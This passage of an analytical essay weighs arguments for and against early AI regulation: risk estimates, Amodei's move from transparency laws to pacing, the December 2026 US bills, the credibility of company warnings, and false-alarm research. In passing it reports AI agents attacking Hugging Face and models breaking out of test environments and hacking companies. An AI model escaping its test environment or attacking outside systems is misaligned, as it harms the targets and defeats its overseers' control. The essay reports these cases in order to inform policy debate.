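The dilemma supports both sides of the argument about AI. Advocates of early rules point to the harm that waiting can do. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as a technology that Congress left to regulate itself and is still failing to address. Critics can answer that legislators regulating social media in 2006 would have had to guess what to forbid.

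Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, a good early AI law would be one that an agency can revise or that expires unless legislators renew it. A reporting duty is easy to correct, but it addresses only the first half of the dilemma. It gives the government more information about AI but does not stop businesses from becoming dependent on AI in the meantime.

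### Small chances of very large losses

Even a well-timed law is wasted if the danger never comes. But the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that a danger doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention. His title sums up a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman later asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

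Price suggests using commercial aviation's accident rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, because there are millions of flights, while superhuman AI might be developed only once. Still, the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something similar, which is far above one in 10 million.

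He concludes that the burden of proof should be much heavier for a scientist who wants to dismiss AI catastrophe than for one who wants to investigate it. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

This establishes that people should assess the risk seriously, but whether a particular law is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening over ten years and would cost $10 trillion, and a law would remove a tenth of that risk. The law lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, so its expected benefit is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If companies spend $2 billion complying with it, the expected benefit is five times what they spend.

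All these numbers are invented, and small changes to the story reverse the answer:

- If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, the expected benefit falls to $100 million, and the law costs 20 times what it is worth.
- If the chance is 1% but the law also delays AI products worth $500 billion a year by one month, it costs another $42 billion or so, and again fails.
- If the law does nothing to reduce the risk, it is worth nothing, however high the risk.

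Speakers most often overlook the third case, because they argue at length about the size of the danger and assume their remedy would work.

In a 2024 essay, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that legislators can't avoid the choice. But if the law is justified at a 1% risk and not at 0.01%, and nobody can say which figure is nearer the truth, the calculation does little to settle whether to pass it. It does support funding research to improve the estimate.

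Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection, in which someone threatens a loss so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. By that reasoning, an infinite loss would justify any law. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but his reply relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Acting early can also do irreversible harm if it delays a medicine and patients die waiting for it. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, says he feels this personally. A fair comparison of the risks has to count these deaths as well as those from a catastrophe.

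### From transparency to pacing

Amodei has asked governments to do more as the danger he describes has grown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he explained why he had earlier settled for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents but don't determine which models they may release. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

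He had seen this happen at his own company, Anthropic. When it wrote fixed safety requirements for its future models, the ones that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort of complying, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, so Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft that closely follows the state laws. The draft would mainly require large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and issue a report with each new frontier model.

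Events did not follow this order exactly, because Amodei had already asked senators for compulsory tests in 2023. Transparency was at first a smaller request. He also gives two reasons for it, that it was the right policy when the risks were unclear and that such measures "felt like all that was possible". Someone could agree that nothing more was possible without agreeing that transparency was the right policy.

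By June 2026 he thought the risks were no longer in doubt. His main evidence was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He now wanted outsiders to test all models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, but only for those four dangers and with protection against political favouritism. He thought it was too early for controls like those on nuclear materials.

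In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Two were familiar: risk assessments and outside testing. The other three were evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already listed some tentative ways for the US to pace its own companies. It responded to a letter from late July in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* suggests that the extra time could go into better security around biology laboratories or research on alignment.

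| When | Danger that Amodei described | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Biological misuse in two to three years | Compulsory safety tests, among other measures |
| 2025 | Serious but still unclear in form | Transparency laws |
| June 2026 | Cyber risk here, biological risk perhaps soon | Compulsory outside tests and power to block releases |
| November 2026 | AI speeding up its own development | Evaluators inside companies, speed limits and pacing |

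Matching rules to the evidence conflicts with the second premise if each stage needs a new act of Congress, because the slow process starts again every time the evidence changes. Amodei moved from transparency to pacing in about a year and a half, half the time that the example above allows for a single law. Congress could avoid this repeated delay by giving an agency powers before it needs them, but officials would then hold broad powers over the industry, with few rules about when to use them.

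### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three federal bills would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills as they stood on 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
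| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main rule | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Models must meet standards set by government |
| Limits on pace | None directly | None directly | Government may limit growth in capabilities |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
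| Status | Revised version; no vote | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the reworked bill went to two House committees on 23 July with Obernolte as a sponsor, though he is not formally on the latest version.

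The July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is the middle ground that Amodei described in 2023, well short of extinction. Companies that break the rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

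Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and it would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If capabilities double every six months, they would increase another eightfold in that time.

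The sponsors of the proposed AI safety legislation argue mainly from dangers they say are already here. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Beyer cites recent incidents as well as experts' warnings.

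On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other outside groups, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, had also written to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and wanted strong state laws to remain in force. The FRONTIER Act doesn't meet their minimum because it has no binding standards.

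None of these bills is law, and any that this Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The same applies to older proposals, such as the one by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote in September.

### The case for waiting

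Opponents of early rules argue that legislators who act before they understand a danger will probably regulate the wrong thing, and that everyone will then live with the mistake for years. This is a better argument than saying that nothing bad has happened yet, and the EU's experience gives it some support. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared.

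The most detailed debate over whether to regulate before the danger arrives took place in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Bengio and Hinton supported it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt university research and open-source developers, who publish their models and can't control what others do with them. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill and wrote two public letters on it.

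Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law.

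Newsom's objection to the size threshold looks weaker now. The main scares of 2026, OpenAI's swarm and Mythos Preview, came from the kind of large developer that SB 1047 targeted. This suggests that training cost was a reasonable first guess at where new dangers would appear, though cheaper models may reach the same abilities later. It doesn't prove that the bill would have prevented anything.

A harder problem is that some of the necessary methods don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the June federal draft relied on tests, measures of loss of control and a profession of certified assessors that nobody had yet built. Its main concern was that the draft could have removed state laws before the federal replacement worked. The December bills avoid that gap by leaving stronger state laws alone, but they still need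 the assessors.

During the pandemic, governors got emergency powers quickly but took months to work out which businesses were essential and when they could reopen. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, calls this kind of failure an "empty mandate". Advocates of early regulation can use this example to argue that if the methods for applying such powers take years to build, governments should start building them well before they need them.

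Early rules can also protect established companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. Critics suspect that some companies want regulation for this reason. Legislators can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did with its cost threshold, but a small company may then hesitate to grow past the threshold.

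Until recently, the federal government also saw regulation mainly as a burden. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration set out to remove rules that might slow US companies competing with China, while the states kept passing AI laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, factories and government offices take much longer to find uses for it, change how they work and learn to trust it. On this view, the table of doublings measures the wrong thing, because AI changes society only as fast as people adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, for instance by strengthening computer security, which helps no matter who builds a dangerous model. They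 also warn that restricting who may develop AI would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure.

This argument is persuasive about jobs and public services but less so about the dangers that worry Amodei, some of which don't depend on wide adoption. A company can use its own model to build the next one without any outside customers, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents didn't depend on anyone adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the attack did little damage and that better defences would limit the next one.

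Other academics, including Li, have called for policy based on scientific evidence. They want to know a model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. That standard is sensible for a strict law but harder to defend as a condition for any law at all, because AI companies hold much of the evidence. Stephen Casper and colleagues made this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and argued that early regulation should aim to produce the missing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour measures that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting, so the two sides mostly agree on the least burdensome measures.

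The government can exert control over AI companies even before a statute is passed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI limited a launch in 2026 at the government's request, and that the Trump administration then cleared its GPT-5.6 model for wide release in July. No law required this approval. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that officials are relying on powers never meant for frontier AI, some of them legally doubtful, and that the companies get no due process. People who dislike regulation because they distrust officials might therefore prefer a clear law to the current arrangement.

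### Remedies too small for the danger

Other critics accept the danger but think the remedies are too weak. They can point to Amodei's November essay, which proposed that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times attributed the difference to commercial pressure to satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

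Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The forecast is only as reliable as the model behind it, but the explanation for the short delay is plausible regardless of the exact figures.

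The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop.

Amodei replies that 14 days is a small first step, which Anthropic may lengthen, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. A company that waits 14 days also has to develop ways of enforcing the wait, which it could use for a longer one. But this only defends the measure as practice for a later one, and doesn't make it adequate to a danger that Amodei had placed 6 to 12 months away.

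Parra-Orlandoni finds the same mismatch well beyond Anthropic. Companies, institutes and campaigners describe a threat to civilisation and then propose tests, reports and scorecards. She argues that talk of danger calls for limits and blame, while talk of risk calls for measurement and management. People who believe in the danger find audits inadequate, and people used to managing risks find the talk of catastrophe unanalytical.

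Some of this mismatch comes from the argument for early action. Advocates win over doubters by asking for measures that are worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong, and such measures will usually look too small if the forecast is right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that an industry in a commercial race should police itself, and a waiting period that a company sets for itself is more open to that doubt than one required by law. Listeners can't tell from a modest request whether the speaker thinks the danger is modest, expects legislators to refuse anything larger, or doesn't want to fall behind competitors.

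## Company warnings, commercial interest and false alarms

Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and people at both companies have warned that AI could soon be very dangerous. Critics suspect these warnings are good for business. They argue that talk of danger advertises the product's power, and that the rules the companies ask for would favor the firms already ahead.

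### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, communication professor Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. A buyer may conclude that AI capable of ending civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as email. Serazio grants that the risks can be real and does not accuse anyone of lying, but says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

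This makes the charge hard to refute, because no evidence about the speakers' intentions could count against it. But the charge implies that fear sells, and some of Serazio's own research suggests otherwise. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction helps to sell AI, it probably works better on investors than on everyday users. Even investors could be put off, since a frightening product also attracts regulators and lawsuits.

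In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and says that the industry itself imposed the extinction story on public debate. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, so the danger seems to prove their genius. He also complains that news coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic assumed that the people who build AI must know best, although Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher.

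Ball has a point about expertise, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on how societies respond to one. His history is less convincing, because he himself mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all. The industry gave an existing story a much larger audience, which is a less serious charge than imposing the story.

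Versions of the charge date back to at least the 2023 debate. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several, including claims that talk of existential risk encourages investment and lets executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Some critics add that academics and campaigners who talk about existential risk may unintentionally promote corporate interests. That may be true, but it applies to anyone who gives the warning, so it can't help a listener decide whom to believe.

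### Rules that suit the leader

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the industry they cover. Karpf fears this outcome, although he believes Amodei is sincere. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has.

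Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the outside evaluators who would work inside each company. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's investors fund better salaries, the evaluators lose their independence. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

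This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, but a weaker one to the legally required evaluators Amodei proposed in November, after Karpf wrote. The pay gap would remain, though Congress could reduce it by funding the evaluators from a levy on the companies.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers wanted less competition. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to read the law closely, but did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. A chief executive who sells AI can be in both positions, fearing the technology and gaining from rules that limit competition.

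### What a company that did not believe it would do

The less likely a company would be to issue a warning it didn't believe, the more informative the warning is. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 asked how employers could identify able workers when every applicant claims to be able. They can offer higher pay to applicants with more education. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that this separates able applicants from the rest only if getting an education is so much harder for the less able that it isn't worth their while to pretend.

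So an expensive signal is good only if it costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), economists have used the same theory to explain lavish advertising that contains almost no information.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company believes its own warnings. The table shows how three actions should change that estimate. All the percentages are invented.

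| What the company does | Chance if it believes the warning | Chance if it does not | Listener's new estimate that it believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Says nothing | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Gives up a profitable release | 40% | 5% | 89% |

The first row uses a high probability that a company would publish a warning it does not believe, because the critics may be right that warnings are good publicity. A published warning therefore changes the estimate only a little, while silence changes it more, since a company that was afraid would probably say so.

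Essays and interviews belong in the first row. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a similar point about the ethical principles that AI companies publish, which may be no guide to how a company will behave. Statements that are easy to make become more useful when the same speaker makes them repeatedly to the same audience, because the audience can check the earlier ones and the speaker has a reputation to lose.

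Holding back a product costs a company more than issuing a warning. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured most of a huge new market. A company that cared only about sales would probably have released Claude first, but nobody in early 2022 knew how large the market would be, so Anthropic may not have realised what it was giving up. Outsiders also rarely know how good a shelved model was, and a company gives up little revenue by shelving a disappointing one.

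Delays in training are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic lost time in a close race when it delayed training for six weeks in 2026. But a delay does less harm to a leader than to a company that is behind, and Anthropic used the time to fix security problems, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. *Decoding Intentions*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends costly signals but acknowledges that they can confuse some audiences and that transparency can conflict with security. When a company withholds details of a dangerous capability for good reasons, its warning is harder to check.

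Resignations are better evidence of sincerity. Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, when someone who thought the danger was hype would have had good reason to stay and keep the equity. He did gain a large audience, which some people would value more than money. His resignation is also stronger evidence of what he believes than of what the company believes.

How much a company gives up by supporting a binding rule depends on the rule. It loses little by supporting tests that it already runs. A limit on how fast everyone may improve could even preserve the leader's advantage, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November does rather well by this measure, because it is much longer than the one Anthropic had adopted. This counts against Karpf's claim that Amodei wants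 only what Anthropic already does. But a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic would give up much less by supporting it than by waiting that long alone.

### Sincere speakers can be wrong

Proof that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings would not settle whether the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that it is, and that the leaders would have an 80% chance of believing in the danger if it were real and a 50% chance if it were not, because people who already worried about AI founded the company. Learning that the leaders are sincere would then raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 15%, while learning that they are not would lower it to about 4%.

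Listeners naturally look for a more neutral source. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, the writer distrusts the thinkers behind the idea of existential risk but accepts that the risk may be real. A friend recommended a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US government. The writer found the report's proposals sensible, but its footnotes led overwhelmingly to the same thinkers, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so it was not an independent source.

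Evidence that does not depend on anyone's character is more useful. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is better evidence than an essay because the target was another company, Hugging Face, which could examine its own systems. Tests that outsiders can repeat are better still.

### GPT-2 and the first famous warning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Headlines called it too dangerous to release. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, helped develop GPT-2.

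OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and ending with 1.5 billion. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, the company reasoned that larger models usually write more reliably, so it could study the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the next one.

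OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the company's research partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. Another team found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had already released larger models.

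People often remember OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm, and they are mostly right about that model. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) also warned that the problems with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". That prediction held up well. In 2024, OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China and Iran had used its later models in propaganda campaigns, though few of these reached many people.

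The delay was only weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because the company did not yet sell language models and so gave up little revenue. It probably also benefited from the attention. During those nine months it set up a profit-making arm and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a different reason for the delay. He said people would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and OpenAI was creating them because none existed. Such a practice run can be worthwhile even if the first model is harmless, but "too dangerous to release" is a poor way to describe the exercise.

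### What false alarms do to later warnings

Serazio opens his article by describing the fears of 2023 as if they were new, then reveals that they are old, implying that people have heard them before. Researchers call the loss of trust that follows false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and have studied it most closely in weather warnings.

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, whose average estimate was only 39%. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report taking shelter or other precautions. False alarms mostly left people relieved and grateful, and 58% said one would make them more likely to listen next time. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence, however, and 44% also said they would be more critical of later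 warnings.

An earlier study of actual responses to tornado warnings found the opposite. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. They estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. They urged caution about this result because a lot of earlier research had found no such effect.

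Studies of casualties also suggest that false alarms do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) found a similar pattern across 127 Japanese municipalities during the 2018 floods. Neither study could assign false alarms at random, and places where forecasting is hard may be more dangerous for other reasons.

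Experiments avoid that problem. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,000 people in the UK. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against extreme weather. The points were worth real money. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities and another received forecasts that exaggerated the risk. False alarms occurred in 13% of seasons in the first group and 48% in the second.

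In the tenth season, all groups received accurate forecasts. Among people who saw a warning, those whose earlier forecasts had been accurate offered 330 points on average, and those whose earlier forecasts had exaggerated the danger offered 305. This difference was small (0.2 standard deviations). A third group, whose earlier forecasts had missed many dangers, offered 349. The probability stated in the forecast mattered more than any of these histories.

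*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

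The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but weaker than the fable suggests. Forecasters have some advantages over AI companies, though. The weather service has nothing to sell, and people learn within the hour whether the tornado came. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only minutes, whereas an AI law may cost billions of dollars.

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 is a closer comparison, because critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of inventing a pandemic to enrich drug companies. US officials estimated that swine flu killed between 8,870 and 18,300 Americans in its first year, compared with about 36,000 in an average year of seasonal flu. Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, surveyed 602 Swiss adults in the spring of 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions covered,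 most of all in the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. Because the researchers had no comparison group that hadn't lived through the pandemic, they couldn't tell how much of the fall it caused.

Some of the distrust came before anyone could know how the pandemic would end. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* reports that in the early stages, over two-thirds of people in UK surveys thought the media were exaggerating. These people were also less likely to intend to get vaccinated.

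In *The “Fake Pandemic” Charge Goes Mainstream and WHO’s Credibility Nosedives* (2010), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman and his co-author call the accusation against the WHO absurd but blame the organisation for making it believable. They argue that the WHO was right to warn early. In their view, its worst mistake was refusing to say later that the pandemic had been mild, and it was also slow to admit that people had reason to worry about its advisers' ties to drug companies. This is one analysis of one case, but it suggests that a company can protect its credibility by disclosing its interests and admitting when a danger turns out smaller than it feared.

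### Making a warning possible to score

Many warnings about AI are probabilistic, so they are hard to judge when the harm doesn't occur. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose one expert says exactly 10%, another says 1%, and a listener trusts them equally. The first expert gives a decade without catastrophe a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so if the decade passes safely, the listener's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 48%. One safe decade is almost no evidence against a 10% warning, though many people will feel that it proves the warning wrong.

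Conditional warnings, such as Amodei's 2023 forecast about biology, are even harder to judge. If companies add safeguards and the predicted harm doesn't occur, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was right.

Volcanologists have the same difficulty. In 1976, officials evacuated tens of thousands of people around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe, and the feared eruption did not happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that later assessments judged the evacuation justified. It also argues that people lose trust fastest when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. This approach could help with AI warnings too, but a permanent "raised risk" with no date or threshold can never be proved wrong, and listeners would be right to distrust it.

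A better approach is to forecast the steps that would come before a catastrophe. A company could, for example, give a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 novices using its best model will complete a specified laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. If it published twenty such forecasts at 70%, about fourteen should come true. If only five did, listeners would have good reason to discount its larger warnings. If nineteen did, its probabilities would have been too low.

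Dates and thresholds make mistakes easier to see, which is presumably why many speakers avoid them. But they also make a warning harder to fake, because a company that did not believe its forecasts would be publishing dates it expected to be wrong.

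## Randomised experiments on the public

Some critics object to warnings about extinction, even from sincere speakers with nothing to sell, because they think talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Part of this "distraction hypothesis" is a claim about how people react to messages, so researchers can test it by experiment.

### What the critics fear

The 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made the familiar complaints that doomsday talk attracts investment and lets executives crowd others out of the discussion. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI and so weakens the case for regulating the industry. These claims could all be true even if doomsday talk made no reader less worried about biased software.

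In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) argued against the editorial. They noted that by that summer the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk, which was part of what the critics objected to.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms they thought people were neglecting, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged the public and regulators not to be misled. They also claimed that language models cannot reason, which now looks wrong, but their complaint about misdirected regulatory attention doesn't depend on that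 claim.

Bender still held this view in May 2026. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2026) reports that she told the BBC the AI companies' warnings were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power. Critics in the same BBC story said the warnings drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Albergotti (2026) restated the idea in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* on 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He argued that people who blindly believe AI could kill everyone will miss real risks, including economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. Much of that upheaval is also still to come, so he fears one future danger will distract from another.

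Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the two kinds of risk need not compete, because work on AI's current problems could help prevent the extreme ones. For instance, an auditor who can find out why a model discriminates has some of the skills needed to find out why it deceives.

### Three experiments on headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants, 10,800 in all. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

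The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times*.

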